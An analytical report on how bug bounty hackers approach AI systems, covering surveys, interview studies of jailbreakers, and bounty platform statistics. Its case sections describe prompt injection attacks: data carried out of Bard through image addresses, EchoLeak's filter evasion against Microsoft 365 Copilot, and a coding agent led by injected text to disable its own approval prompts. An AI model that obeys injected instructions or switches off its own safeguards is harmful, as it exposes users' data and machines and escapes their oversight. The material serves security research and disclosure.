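Bugcrowd compares that 45 percent with the 78 percent who in 2020 expected hackers to stay ahead of AI for the next ten years. The two surveys asked different questions, although Bugcrowd describes them as the same. Someone who expected AI to catch up in fifteen years would have been among the 78 percent in 2020, but in 2023 would have had to choose between "within five years" and "never". Confidence probably fell after ChatGPT appeared, but these figures don't show by how much.

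The change of six percentage points between 2023 and 2025 is small, given how far the models advanced. Hackers may have seen the models' limits firsthand. They may also have interpreted "outperform" generously, since someone can be worse than AI at writing scripts but better at finding flaws. Or people who could no longer compete may have stopped hacking and so not answered the later surveys. HackerOne's 2025 sample has the same problem, because it included only people with a recent valid report.

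Respondents to HackerOne's survey were not much worried about hackbots, AI agents that search for flaws and submit reports with little or no human direction. Asked what hackbots would do over the next three years, with several answers allowed, 66 percent expected them to improve hackers' own work, 43 percent thought they would mainly find simple bugs, and only 12 percent thought they would replace human hackers. In Bugcrowd's surveys, 28 percent of respondents in 2023 and 30 percent in 2024 believed that AI would eventually match hackers' creativity.

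Hackers were also confident about attacking AI. In 2024, 73 percent of Bugcrowd's respondents felt able to find vulnerabilities in AI-powered apps, and 93 percent agreed that companies using AI tools had given attackers a new way in. Yet when YesWeHack asked which kinds of target its users were most comfortable testing, only 13 percent chose AI models and interfaces, compared with 98 percent for web applications. These answers are compatible, because an experienced web hacker can reasonably expect to find ordinary bugs in an app with a chatbot without necessarily being able to carry out a prompt injection.

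In 2024, 41 percent of hackers told Bugcrowd that fewer than a tenth of organisations were adequately prepared for AI security. Only 17 percent of chief information security officers agreed. Bugcrowd attributes the gap to hackers seeing AI exploits every day. Hackers do see more failures than most executives, but they also look for weak systems and earn more when companies believe they need outside help. The executives have the opposite incentive, because admitting that companies are unprepared reflects badly on them.

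### The jump from 21 to 71 percent

The most striking change in any of these surveys is probably a mistake. Bugcrowd's press release *71% of Hackers Believe AI Technologies Increase the Value of Hacking* (October 2024) contrasted the 71 percent with "only 21%" a year earlier. According to the survey report, Bugcrowd asked hackers the same questions in both years. A rise of 50 percentage points would mean that half the community had changed its mind in twelve months.

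The 21 percent comes from a chart in the 2023 report. Asked whether generative AI can increase the value of hacking, 21 percent apparently said yes, 45 percent said no, and 34 percent said it would in the future. But the chart next to it, on whether AI outperforms hackers, has the same three figures. Its last answer is "No, but I plan to in the future", which makes sense only for a question about whether people use AI. Someone at Bugcrowd seems to have made one chart by copying another without replacing everything.

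The rest of the 2023 report contradicts the chart on value. Bugcrowd states in several places that 91 percent of hackers believed AI had increased the value of hacking or would increase it, but the chart's figures add up to only 55 percent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ethical Hackers Reveal How They Use Generative AI* reported 55 percent at the time, presumably by adding the chart's figures.

Bugcrowd's July 2023 press release, *Hackers Say Generative AI Unlikely to Replace Human Cybersecurity Skills*, gave a third figure, reporting that 64 percent said generative AI had already increased the value of ethical hacking. This fits the 91 percent if another 27 percent expected the increase to happen later. On that reading, the share who said the value had already increased rose gradually from 64 percent in 2023 to 71 percent in 2024 and 74 percent in 2025, much as use did.

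That is the most plausible reconstruction, but the 64 percent may also be an error, since it matches the share who used AI in their hacking. The press release has at least one other error: it puts the share of hackers who don't hack full time at 82 percent and the share who do at 29 percent. It is safest to treat the 2023 figure as unknown and disregard the jump. Bugcrowd's 2026 report still begins the series at 21 percent.

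### Who answers the surveys

All these companies sell access to the people they survey, and the reports are partly advertisements. HackerOne's 2023 report ends by inviting readers to book a meeting with a security expert. A client is more likely to buy if hackers are skilled with AI, can do what AI can't, and think most companies are badly prepared. The surveys support all three points. The platforms can get this result without inventing anything, because they choose the questions and which answers to put in the headline, as HackerOne did when it reported 19 percent as a doubling and left out the 62 percent of two years before.

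The samples range from YesWeHack's 245 people to HackerOne's 2,384. Self-selection is a bigger problem than sample size. If HackerOne had chosen its 408 respondents in 2026 at random, the true value behind the 68 percent would probably be within about five points of it. But the respondents were volunteers, and the platforms don't report how many people they asked. YesWeHack's respondents are fewer than one in 500 of the roughly 130,000 hackers it claims as its community.

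A low response rate distorts a survey most when the people who answer differ from those who don't in the thing being measured. Suppose half of a platform's hackers use AI, and 20 percent of those users answer the survey, but only 10 percent of the other hackers do, because the subject interests them less. Two-thirds of the answers will then come from AI users, so the platform will report that 67 percent of its hackers use AI. A larger sample would not help, because the same imbalance would remain.

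Comparisons over time are also weak because each survey reached different people. In 2023 HackerOne included anyone active in the previous month, but in 2025 it required a recent valid report. The average account on the platform was two and a half years old by then, so many of the 2025 respondents had probably joined after the earlier survey, in which others said they planned to attack AI. HackerOne warns that its year-on-year comparisons reflect differences between independent samples. It could largely avoid the problem by matching each person's answers to the reports that person later submitted, which would show how many of those who planned to attack AI did so.

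The group behind each percentage can also change within a single survey. In HackerOne's 2025 report, 58 percent of respondents were building AI skills, but 82 percent were learning about prompt injection in particular. Both figures can be right only if the second question went to a smaller group or "learning" meant something different in each question.

The gap between the 62 percent who planned to specialise in AI flaws and the 19 percent who focused on them is probably too wide for these problems to explain. They might explain the rise from 22 to 27 percent in the share of Bugcrowd's respondents who believed AI outperforms hackers. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce that rise in random samples of that size, but a modest change in who chose to answer could account for all of it.

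### From plans to headlines

Some of the figures changed again when the press reported them. ITPro's *Two-thirds of ethical hackers using generative AI in bug hunting* covered HackerOne's 2023 survey, in which 53 percent used generative AI. The two-thirds in the headline appears to come from the 66 percent who used it or would use it to write reports. ITPro also reported that 61 percent were "actively using and developing" AI hacking tools, but HackerOne had reported that they planned to. A reader who took the 61 percent as a baseline would conclude that the use of such tools had collapsed by 2025.

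In 2025, HackerOne loosened its wording and reported that 67 percent used "AI or automation tools", a category that could include scripts with no AI in them. In the accompanying press release, HackerOne (2025) stated that 70 percent used AI tools. PortSwigger, the company that makes Burp AI, then announced that "67% of security researchers already use AI in security testing" and presented its product as a leading example. This applied the result of a survey of one platform's successful users to the whole profession. PortSwigger also had a connection to HackerOne's report, which quotes the product manager for Burp AI on how well the tool is doing.

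BetaNews' *Over 80 percent of hackers believe the AI threat landscape is moving* uncritically repeated Bugcrowd's jump from 21 to 71 percent. It also reported a "13 percent increase" in the use of generative AI, but use had risen from 64 to 77 percent, which is 13 percentage points, or about 20 percent. Security Boulevard's *Hackers Turn to AI as Hardware Attacks Surge* (2024) repeated both figures and described the jump as a sign of AI's growing role in cybercrime.

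Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, had similarly reasoned in the 2023 report that if ethical hackers expect AI to make them more effective, criminals must be innovating in the same way. This is a reasonable guess, since criminals can use most of the same tools, but the survey did not measure what criminals were doing, and everyone who answered it was registered with a company that pays people to report flaws.

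## Interviews and case reports: the skills hackers bring to AI systems

The surveys show how many hackers work on AI systems but give little detail about how they do it. Interviews and published accounts of particular flaws give more detail but cover far fewer people.

### Who the hackers are

Most ethical hackers are young men who hack part-time. Of the more than 2,000 people in Bugcrowd's latest survey, 92 percent were 34 or younger, 94 percent were male and about two-thirds hacked part-time. Of the part-timers, 81 percent worked in a security-related field. The average HackerOne user was 26. In HackerOne's 2025 survey, 35 percent of respondents hacked for less than ten hours a week and 29 percent for 30 hours or more.

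India has the largest share of HackerOne's hacker community, at 22 percent, followed by the United States at 15 percent. About a quarter of the community lives outside the top 20 countries. Bugcrowd's list of leading countries also starts with India, followed by Bangladesh and Egypt.

HackerOne puts researchers' average earnings over 12 months at $39,500 and their median earnings at $13,800. These figures probably leave out many people who earned little. HackerOne's programmes paid $81 million in bounties that year, enough for only about 2,050 people to average $39,500.

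The hackers' strengths are in ordinary software. Ninety-six percent of HackerOne's respondents tested web applications, 65 percent tested mobile apps and 63 percent tested APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. When Bugcrowd asked hackers for their strongest skills, 64 percent named network and infrastructure security and 62 percent named software and application security. AI was not among the five most common answers, yet 51 percent listed it among the most valuable skills, just behind application security at 53 percent.

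Neither company reports reconnaissance as a separate skill, but web testing usually starts with it. The hacker maps a target before attacking it, listing its domains, pages and interfaces and looking for any the owner has forgotten. For an AI product, the map also has to include the documents the model reads, the tools it can use and the places its output goes.

Hackers' backgrounds affect what they are likely to notice. At least 79 percent of Bugcrowd's respondents spoke two or more languages, while most testing of AI systems is still limited to English, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Hackers could therefore find failures in languages that a company's staff never tried. But a crowd of young men who work in security is less likely to notice that a chatbot gives poor advice to pregnant women or pensioners, and recruiting more people like them would not help much.

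### Learning to attack AI

In 2025, 82 percent of HackerOne's survey respondents were developing skills in prompt injection, but only 21 percent were learning the security of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data. If HackerOne put these questions only to the 58 percent who were building AI skills, the figures would represent about 48 and 12 percent of all respondents.

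Prompt injection is easier to start learning than testing the connections between models and company files, because anyone can type into a chatbot and see what happens. To test a connection, a hacker needs a working installation and an understanding of how the software checks identities and permissions. This is much closer to what web hackers already do, so the less popular subject may suit them better. It has also become more important as companies give models more tools.

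Hackers in the same survey named a lack of training and experience as obstacles, though it is unclear what these were obstacles to. HackerOne presents both as barriers to adopting AI tools, but the answer about experience specifies "in AI security", which sounds more like a barrier to attacking AI. A shortage of courses may also matter less than it seems. Only 35 percent of Bugcrowd's respondents took courses to keep their skills up, while 80 percent practised on new targets and 75 percent studied tutorials, blogs or videos.

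### What bug hunters want from their work

The fullest independent account of hackers' working lives is based on research that predates ChatGPT. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 hunters in 2019 to list everything that affected their participation, and reduced the answers to 54 factors. They then asked 159 hunters to rate each factor, and interviewed 24 people for an average of 43 minutes. They recruited most of the 159 by contacting hunters who had published a bug report in the first half of 2020.

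They did not average the ratings, because the gap between "very" and "extremely" important may differ from the gap between "moderately" and "very". Instead they used only the order in which each person ranked the factors, and estimated a worth π for each. The probability that a hunter prefers factor j to factor k is then

πⱼ / (πⱼ + πₖ).

Among the benefits of bug hunting, money had a worth score of 0.191, learning 0.170, altruism 0.062 and reputation 0.048. By these scores, a hunter would rank money above reputation about 80 percent of the time, but above learning only 53 percent.

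This seems to contradict Sridhar and Ng's view that pay matters less to hackers than reputation, experience and altruism. But hunters may care about money and still respond weakly to higher bounties if they have little spare time. Someone with a full-time job, for example, may not be able to work more hours when a bounty rises by 10 percent.

Hunters preferred programmes whose technology they already knew. Familiarity had a worth of 0.113 in their choice of programme, against 0.064 for the chance to learn an unfamiliar technology, so they would favour familiarity over learning about 64 percent of the time. They still learned new technology when a bug required it. One interviewee studied GraphQL, a language for requesting data from a server, to attack a product that used it. The preference for familiar technology may help to explain why many hackers planned to specialise in AI but few did.

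Published reports were the most common way to learn, mentioned by 18 of the 24 interviewees. Some read them to follow another hunter's reasoning, and four said they could try the same attack on other companies' products. Although hunters competed to be first, nearly all the interviewees described a community that exchanged information, and eight had made professional contacts through it.

The hunters ranked slow or missing replies as their greatest challenge, followed by disappointment with the response, such as a lower severity rating than they expected. Sixteen interviewees had disagreed with a company's assessment of a bug, and two said they might keep a potential bug to themselves to avoid an argument over scope. AI flaws are harder to reproduce and define, so hunters and companies have more to argue about. Akgul and colleagues did not study reports of AI flaws, but their findings suggest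 that hunters would find reporting such flaws an unattractive way to earn a living.

Uncertain income was another source of stress. Five interviewees gave it as a reason for not hunting full-time, including one who thought they could earn more than 150,000 a year. The sample leaves out most people who tried bug hunting and gave up, so working conditions may be worse than these interviews suggest.

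### The people who first attacked chatbots

In the two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were trying to make language models misbehave for *Summon a Demon and Bind It*. They found interviewees by approaching the most active participants in online discussions and asking each one to suggest others. Some were scientists and engineers at Microsoft or Google. Others included an artist, a game designer, a penetration tester and an inventory manager at a cannabis farm.

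The study uses grounded theory, a method for building an explanation from interviews when too little is known to test a hypothesis. Inie and colleagues asked people to share their screens and attack a model while explaining what they were doing, since skilled people often cannot describe from memory how they work. They attached 265 labels to more than 2,000 passages from the transcripts and grouped the labels until they had a general account. Three researchers shared the early labelling, but one labelled the last 13 interviews alone, so the categories depend heavily on one person's judgement.

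The researchers concluded that the activity had five features. People were looking for a model's limits, meant no harm, worked by hand, built on one another's discoveries, and had what the study calls an alchemist's mindset. They mixed things together to see what happened, without a theory of why it worked. One participant rejected the idea of a toolbox, because people know what their tools do, and called the collection of techniques a "pile of powders and potions".

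Two of these features follow partly from how the researchers chose their subjects. They recruited people who shared attacks openly, so unsurprisingly nobody admitted to malice. They also deliberately studied manual attacks. The study therefore provides little evidence about how many people attack models for criminal purposes or with automated tools.

Inie and colleagues sorted the attacks into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, in five families:

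| Family | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Language | Changes the form of a request, for instance by encoding it or writing it as program code |
| Rhetoric | Persuades or distracts the model, or asks for slightly more at each turn |
| Possible worlds | Describes a setting with different physical or moral rules |
| Fictionalising | Puts the request into a story, a poem or a role |
| Stratagems | Exploits how the system runs, for instance by asking for many replies or starting afresh |

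Most of these take skill with words but little knowledge of computers. One participant drew on experience in improvised comedy. The closest traditional hacking skill is probably social engineering, manipulating people into giving up information or access. About a quarter of Bugcrowd's respondents count it among their strongest skills.

Jailbreaking is also common outside the security world. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 28 percent of about 900 chatbot users had jailbroken one. Roughly equal numbers did it for fun, to explore the chatbot's limits, or to get information it had refused to give. In an experiment by Yu and colleagues with 92 people, which Inie and colleagues cite, users without special training could jailbreak models, though those who rated their own knowledge highly tended to succeed more often.

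Since so many people can make a chatbot misbehave, a professional has to offer something more, and part of that is careful testing. One participant interviewed by Inie and colleagues wrote hidden instructions for a model, including a secret answer and an order never to reveal it. When the model revealed the answer, the participant could be sure that the attack had worked and that the model had not invented a plausible secret. Another participant made a grid of attack methods and groups of people, then worked through the combinations to see whether the model failed more often on race, gender or age.

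Most participants had no such system and kept their prompts in scattered notes and screenshots. Several thought they should be better organised. This would be a serious handicap in a bounty programme, where triage staff have to reproduce the attack. Web hackers already have to write reports that a stranger can follow.

The participants disagreed about which failures mattered. One did not care whether a model said racist things, while others were looking for such output. Inie and colleagues suggest asking whether the user meant to produce the harmful output and whether it affects anyone else. A user who spends twenty turns goading a chatbot into an insult will hardly be shocked by it, but if the chatbot reveals someone else's private information, that person can be harmed no matter how many turns it took.

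Some of the participants' expectations have not held up. One repeated someone else's observation that the classic form of prompt injection seemed not to work against a model from Anthropic, and wondered whether the attack had been useful only from early to late 2022. Prompt injection still ranks first on OWASP's 2026 list. Inie and colleagues thought that particular techniques go out of date sooner than the strategies behind them, and that view has held up better.

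The motives may have changed too. In early 2023 most participants attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity, for fun or because they worried about the technology. Hardly anyone could earn a bounty. Now that companies pay for some of these flaws, the work probably attracts more people who are motivated at least partly by money, like the 74 percent of Bugcrowd's respondents who gave financial gain as a reason for hacking.

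### Red teaming as a job

By 2025 red teaming had become both a job and an academic subject. *Organization Matters* (2025) asked the same questions of red teamers in industry and at universities, including in-house staff, outsourced workers and researchers. Many were in their late teens or twenties. Some had a particular subject to cover, such as race or education, whereas a bounty hunter's scope usually lists websites and apps.

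*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Nineteen were in English, two in Chinese and one in Spanish. The researchers distinguished between people who created their own test data and people who reused existing collections. Reuse saves time and makes it easier to compare models. But a tester who relies on an old collection mostly looks for failures that somebody has already thought of, so many testers can end up missing the same flaws.

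*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reports that most red teamers employed by companies know little about linguistics, culture, history, law or ethics. This is a serious gap if their task is to judge harmful content. Hiring web hackers would not fill it, because most of them also lack training in these fields.

### A hiring chatbot and a guessable password

Published case reports show how hackers combine these skills on a real product. The simplest recent example needed no knowledge of AI at all.

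In June 2025 Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined McHire, a website that McDonald's restaurants use to recruit staff. Olivia, a chatbot made by Paradox.ai, collects applicants' details on the site. Carroll and Curry had seen complaints that Olivia gave nonsensical answers, so they tried prompt injection, but it failed. They then noticed a login page for Paradox's own staff and guessed the username and password, which were both "123456". This made them administrators of a test restaurant.

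They applied for a job at the test restaurant and looked at the messages their browser exchanged with the server. One contained a number slightly above 64 million that identified their application. When they lowered it, they saw other applicants' names, contact details and conversations with Olivia. The server did not check that logged-in users were requesting only their own restaurant's applicants, which is nearly the mistake that Ines found on the airline's website. Paradox disabled the password on the day of the report, fixed the other flaw by the next day and said it would start a bug bounty.

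An expert in language models could have spent weeks on Olivia's answers without learning any of this.

### Data that leaves through a picture

In September 2023 Google gave its chatbot Bard, which it later renamed Gemini, access to users' Gmail, Docs and Drive. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog *Embrace the Red*, tested the feature with Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake. They found that Bard would follow instructions in a document it read, even if a stranger had shared the document. This let them control Bard's reply, but they still needed a way to get the user's data out.

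The researchers used an image to extract data from a user's conversation with Bard. Bard could display images from the web, and a browser that loads an image sends the image's address to the server that hosts it. If Bard put part of the conversation into the address, the server's owner would receive it, and the user would see at most a small picture. Google had tried to prevent this by letting the page load images only from approved addresses, but these included a Google service on which anyone could run a small program. The researchers used such a program to receive the data. Google fixed the flaw about a month after they reported it.

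The new skill was writing text that a model would treat as an instruction and getting the model to assemble the address correctly. The rest came from web security, where hackers had long used images to carry data out of a page and knew to search a list of approved addresses for one that outsiders could control.

In June 2025 researchers at Aim Security published a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. The attacker only had to send an email. When the recipient later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential documents and followed the instructions in it. Microsoft had a filter to detect such instructions, but the researchers got past it by writing as if to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. They also wrote links in a form that a second safeguard missed. As in the earlier attack,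 an image carried the data out through the vendor's own services, which the page trusted.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, repaired it on its own servers, and said that no customers had been affected. The discovery brought publicity to Aim Security, which named the flaw EchoLeak and sold protection for AI systems, but Microsoft's rating is good evidence that the danger was real.

The two attacks were very similar despite being nearly two years apart, so Google's repair evidently did little to protect users of other companies' products. Rehberger and others had published the method. The engineers who connected Copilot to people's email may not have known about it, or they may have known and trusted their filters too much. Either way, someone who had read about the Bard attack had a good idea of where to look for a similar flaw in Copilot.

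### A coding agent that could change its own permissions

In August 2025 Rehberger published a series of flaws in AI coding agents, which write and run programs for software developers. One was in GitHub Copilot, which runs inside Microsoft's code editor and is a different product from the office assistant. The agent normally needed the developer's approval to run a command, but it could change files in the project without approval. Rehberger noticed that one of those files held the setting that controlled whether commands needed approval.

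An attacker could therefore hide instructions in code or a web page that the agent was likely to read. The agent would switch off the requests for approval and then run any command the attacker chose on the developer's computer. The editor gave the agent access to every file in the project, as though the agent would act only for the developer.

Security specialists call this privilege escalation, which means using limited access to gain more. Hackers have looked for writable settings files for decades, but this attack was new because the attacker had to persuade a program with legitimate access to change the file instead of changing it directly. Williams, in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, argues that the most valuable findings come from people who understand how a system should work and can see where it doesn't. Williams helped to produce HackerOne's 2025 report and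 so is not a neutral observer, but this case fits the description well.

Microsoft replied that it already knew of the problem and released a fix that August. At least two other researchers had reported it independently. Once hackers understood that agents could be turned against their users, several evidently thought to check the same file, as one would expect if they were reading the same blogs and testing the same products.

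### Machine-learning specialists and web hackers

In the attacks on Bard and both Copilots, the hackers had to get an instruction into the model and find something in the surrounding software that made it harmful for the model to follow that instruction. People with a background in machine learning should be better at the first task, and web hackers at the second.

The interviews partly support this. Some of the techniques that Inie and colleagues recorded depend on knowing how models work. For example, models divide text into short units called tokens, and a few rare tokens make them behave strangely. Specialists are more likely to measure how often an attack succeeds and to ask whether it works on other models. Web hackers rarely need statistics, because the bugs they find usually work every time.

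But knowing machine learning was not enough. One professional red team told Inie and colleagues that it had started with academic methods for attacking AI systems, which suited models that output a number. For models that output text, the team had to start again and built new tools by doing what people on Twitter were doing.

Web hackers and machine-learning specialists might do better together. Suppose an attack needs both an injection and a way to exploit it, and a web hacker has a 10 percent chance of managing the first and a 50 percent chance of finding the second. For a machine-learning specialist, the chances are reversed. Each has a 5 percent chance of completing the attack alone, so the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 10 percent if they work separately, compared with 25 percent if they work as a team and each takes the step they are better at.

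A bounty programme that pays whoever reports first does little to bring such people together. Forty percent of Bugcrowd's respondents hacked in a team, and another 44 percent wanted to but had not found teammates. Sixty percent said they found more critical flaws in a team. That figure may partly reflect the kind of people who join teams, but it fits the calculation.

Neither group is likely to find every failure. A specialist who studies only the model would miss the guessable password at Paradox, and a web hacker may not notice that a chatbot's medical advice is wrong. To measure the difference properly, a company would have to give both groups the same product and amount of time, and count the failures each found.

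### The attempts nobody publishes

People seldom publish reports of searches that found nothing, so case reports can't show how hard a product is to break. Four successful attacks might have taken four attempts or four thousand, and a product with no published flaws may be secure or may have been tested by few hackers. We know that Carroll and Curry failed to inject instructions into Olivia only because they then found something else to report.

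The interviews are similarly biased toward people who succeeded. Inie and colleagues looked for people who had become known by posting successful attacks, and one interviewee, who belonged to a group that tested models, could not recall the group ever failing. Someone who had tried and given up might have answered differently.

Choosing only cases that the company has fixed also favours flaws in the software around a model over jailbreaks. Engineers can fix the software by removing a permission or blocking an address, but they can often only make jailbreaks rarer. A collection of fixed flaws will therefore make web hacking skills look more important than they are across all AI failures.

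Other discoveries never reach the company. Sixty-five percent of Bugcrowd's respondents had at some point not reported a vulnerability because they could not find a clear way to do so. Bugcrowd sells reporting channels, so it benefits from a high figure, and the question was not limited to AI. But Longpre and colleagues found that even AI researchers often did not know where to send a report, so some of the flaws hackers have found in AI products are probably still there.

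## Bounty platform records of flaws found in AI products

Bounty platforms keep records of every report that hackers submit, including the many that go unpublished, so their totals are a useful check on case reports. But the platforms choose which statistics to release, and they mostly release percentages. AI developers have disclosed even less about what hackers find in their products.

### HackerOne's year to June 2025

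Between July 2024 and June 2025, hackers on HackerOne submitted 210 percent more valid reports of flaws in AI systems than in the previous year, and clients paid 339 percent more for them. Some press accounts have confused these with reports that hackers wrote using AI. Reports of prompt injection rose by 540 percent and reports of models disclosing sensitive information by 152 percent. In the other eight categories on OWASP's list, HackerOne recorded changes ranging from a 5 percent fall to a 233 percent rise.

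HackerOne gave these figures without the number of reports behind them. A rise in prompt injection reports from 10 to 64 would give the same percentage as a rise from 1,000 to 6,400. It is also unclear what HackerOne counts as an AI flaw. Its examples of AI security issues include "exposed endpoints", an ordinary web flaw in which outsiders can reach server addresses they shouldn't. By that standard, the guessable password behind the McDonald's hiring chatbot might count too.

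Valid AI reports rose to 3.10 times their earlier level and total rewards for them rose to 4.39 times, so the average reward per report rose by about 42 percent (4.39 ÷ 3.10 = 1.42). The average bounty for flaws of all kinds rose by only 4 percent, to $1,090.

Part of that 42 percent increase came from a change in what hackers reported. In its 2024 report, HackerOne listed average payouts of $401 for AI safety reports and $689 for AI security reports. Safety accounted for 55 percent of AI reports then and 35 percent a year later. At the 2024 rates, this shift alone would have raised the average payout by 11 percent, from about $531 to $588. The further increase of about 28 percent must have come from higher rates, more serious flaws, or a larger share of reports going to programmes that pay at all.

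Even so, rewards for AI flaws probably remained low. If $531 is roughly the right starting point, the average AI reward in the year to June 2025 was about $750, nearly a third less than the average for all flaws.

### Safety and security findings

HackerOne counts harmful output as a safety issue and attacks on data or systems as security issues. Safety issues fell from 55 to 35 percent of AI reports, but the number of safety reports rose. If there were 310 AI reports for every 100 in the first year, safety reports would have roughly doubled, from 55 to about 109, while security reports would have more than quadrupled, from 45 to about 202.

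This calculation reads HackerOne's wording loosely. The 55 percent was a share of reports "submitted", which may include invalid ones. Taken literally, the 35 percent was a share of the 210 percent increase, not of all reports in the later year. On that reading, safety reports rose to 2.3 times their earlier number and security reports to 4.0 times, so the general picture is the same.

A few clients may account for much of the change. HackerOne noted in 2024 that safety reports made up most of the total, although only a limited number of programmes accepted them. It said these reports were more numerous and earned less because safety problems are easier to find and report. If one large client had closed its safety programme, the share of safety reports could have dropped sharply even if no model had become safer.

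### More programmes, fewer reports in each

HackerOne also counted 1,121 programmes that had AI in scope or had received a valid AI report, more than half of the roughly 1,950 on the platform. The count was 270 percent higher than the year before, which implies about 303 that year.

The number of programmes therefore rose to 3.70 times its earlier level, while the number of reports rose to only 3.10 times, so the average programme received about 16 percent fewer AI reports. If the original 303 programmes each received as many reports as before, the 818 new ones needed only 78 percent as many each to produce the whole increase. The new programmes could therefore explain the increase even if hackers became no better at attacking AI and AI products became no worse.

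New programmes may have had fewer reports because many of them added AI partway through the year. The number of AI programmes also depends partly on the number of reports, because a client that never mentions AI in its scope is included in the 1,121 once a hacker files a valid report about its chatbot. HackerOne's press release omitted this detail and described all 1,121 programmes as having included AI in scope. Some of those clients may not have decided to invite AI testing.

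A better measure would follow the same programmes from year to year and divide the number of reports they receive by the number of hackers who tested them. HackerOne has data on reports and the people who file them, but not on people who look and find nothing.

### The small increase in 2026

For its 2026 report, HackerOne announced that valid AI flaw reports had grown by 222 percent in two years. If this figure and the earlier 210 percent increase are measured from the same year, AI flaw reports grew by only about 4 percent in the latest year, from 3.10 to 3.22 times the base. Valid reports of all kinds rose by about 9 percent over the same period, from 84,900 to 92,194, so AI's share of the total would have fallen slightly.

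Both reports appear to measure change from the year to June 2024. The 2025 report compared the year to June 2025 with the year before it, and the 2026 report uses data for the year to June 2026, two years after that starting point.

HackerOne may not have counted the same reports in that base year both times. It has changed earlier figures before. In 2024 it reported 78,042 valid reports of all kinds, but the 7 percent increase it announced in 2025 implies an earlier total of about 79,300. It also gave the average bounty as $1,116 in 2024 and then described an average of $1,090 as a 4 percent rise.

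Suppose HackerOne's count for the year to June 2025 is unchanged, but its new count for the base year is r times the old one. Growth in the latest year is then

3.22r / 3.10 − 1.

If r is 1.017, the same as the revision to the total, AI reports grew by about 6 percent, which is still slow. For them to have grown by 50 percent, r would have to be about 1.44, meaning that HackerOne's revised count of AI reports in the base year was 44 percent higher than its first count. A correction that large would be strange for a count of all reports, but it is conceivable for a category as loosely defined as "AI".

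HackerOne appears to have changed how it sorts AI reports. Its 2025 chart used OWASP's 2023 categories, while its 2026 figures use names from OWASP's later list. Reports of misinformation rose 455 percent over two years. The nearest category in the older list was overreliance, and no category except prompt injection had grown by more than 233 percent by mid-2025. If misinformation and overreliance are the same category, those reports rose by at least two-thirds in a year when all AI reports rose by 4 percent. This is possible if other kinds of report fell, but HackerOne may also have moved reports from one category to another.

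So the two figures probably use the same base year, but they may use different definitions. A slowdown is the most natural reading of them, and it would match the usual decline in finds within a single programme. Companies may also have improved their defences or narrowed what they accept. HackerOne could settle this by publishing the number of AI reports for each of the three years, counted in the same way.

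An increase in valid reports does not mean that companies have repaired more flaws. Across all types of flaw, the number of valid reports still open on HackerOne, which sells help with clearing such backlogs, rose by 131 percent between 2024 and 2026, even though the average time to resolve a report fell from 135 days to 62.

### Leaked prompts and the OWASP list

System prompt leakage, the exposure of developers' hidden instructions, was the fastest-growing category in the 2026 summary, up 557 percent in two years. OWASP first gave it a separate category in November 2024, several months after the base year ended.

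Before then, triage staff had to file a leaked prompt under another category. They might have chosen prompt injection if the hacker had tricked the model into revealing the prompt, or sensitive information disclosure if the prompt contained a password. If hackers had submitted 100 reports of leaked prompts each year, and staff had labelled 14 of them as prompt leakage in the first year and 92 in the last, HackerOne would have recorded a rise of 557 percent even though only the labels had changed.

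HackerOne could avoid this by re-sorting the old reports under the new list. Even then, the new category may have changed what hackers submit. Once OWASP recognises leaked prompts as a risk, a hacker has a better argument that a client should accept one as a flaw, and more people look for them. If the starting number was small, the percentage would also make the rise look larger than it was, since going from 7 reports to 46 is also a 557 percent increase.

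The same problem affects prompt injection if staff have moved some of its reports to the newer category. HackerOne has described similar relabelling for ordinary software. In the year to June 2025, reports of improper authorisation fell by 9 percent while two closely related categories rose by 18 and 29 percent. HackerOne attributed the changes to more precise labelling and warned clients not to mistake the fall for an improvement.

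The total for all AI reports is less sensitive to such changes, because moving a report from one AI category to another does not affect the total. It changes only when staff start or stop counting a flaw as an AI flaw.

### Who earns the money

Bounties on HackerOne go mostly to a small group of hackers and come mostly from a small group of clients. The company paid out $81 million through its bounty programmes in the year to June 2025, for flaws of all kinds, including those in AI.

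| Group | Amount | Share of all bounties |
|---|---|---|
| 10 highest-earning researchers | $7.6 million | 9% |
| 100 highest-earning researchers | $31.8 million | 39% |
| 10 highest-paying programmes | $21.6 million | 27% |
| 100 highest-paying programmes | $51.4 million | 63% |

The amounts for the hundred researchers make sense only as one year's income, although HackerOne at one point calls the researchers "all-time earners". The highest earner made $1,079,738 in 12 months. The hundred researchers' share is close to the 44 percent that Zrahia and colleagues found for Bugcrowd's hundred most active users over a much longer period.

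The average active programme paid $42,000 in the year, but the ten largest averaged more than $2 million each, and those outside the top hundred averaged about $16,000. A large client could therefore noticeably change the platform's AI totals by adding its AI products to its programme's scope or removing them.

HackerOne has not published a similar breakdown for AI flaws, so we don't know whether the same few people find most of them. The 2024 prices help explain why so few hackers specialised. At the average rates, a researcher would have needed about 57 AI security reports or 99 AI safety reports to earn $39,500, the average annual income HackerOne reports for its researchers. A hacker who already earned a good living finding flaws in websites would have had little financial reason to switch to AI.

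### OpenAI's three programmes

AI developers also set their own bounties, and OpenAI's have depended heavily on the kind of flaw. In April 2023, OpenAI launched its first bug bounty, which covered only security flaws (OpenAI, 2023). Hundreds of people signed up and found 14 flaws within 24 hours, according to *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023). The top reward was $20,000.

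OpenAI left safety problems out of the programme. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes its explanation that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Brundage and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty when they suggested paying for some flaws that nobody could yet repair. OpenAI now pays for such flaws, but only a few kinds.

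| Programme | What it pays for | Top reward | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Bug Bounty | Security flaws in OpenAI's products and systems | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Open |
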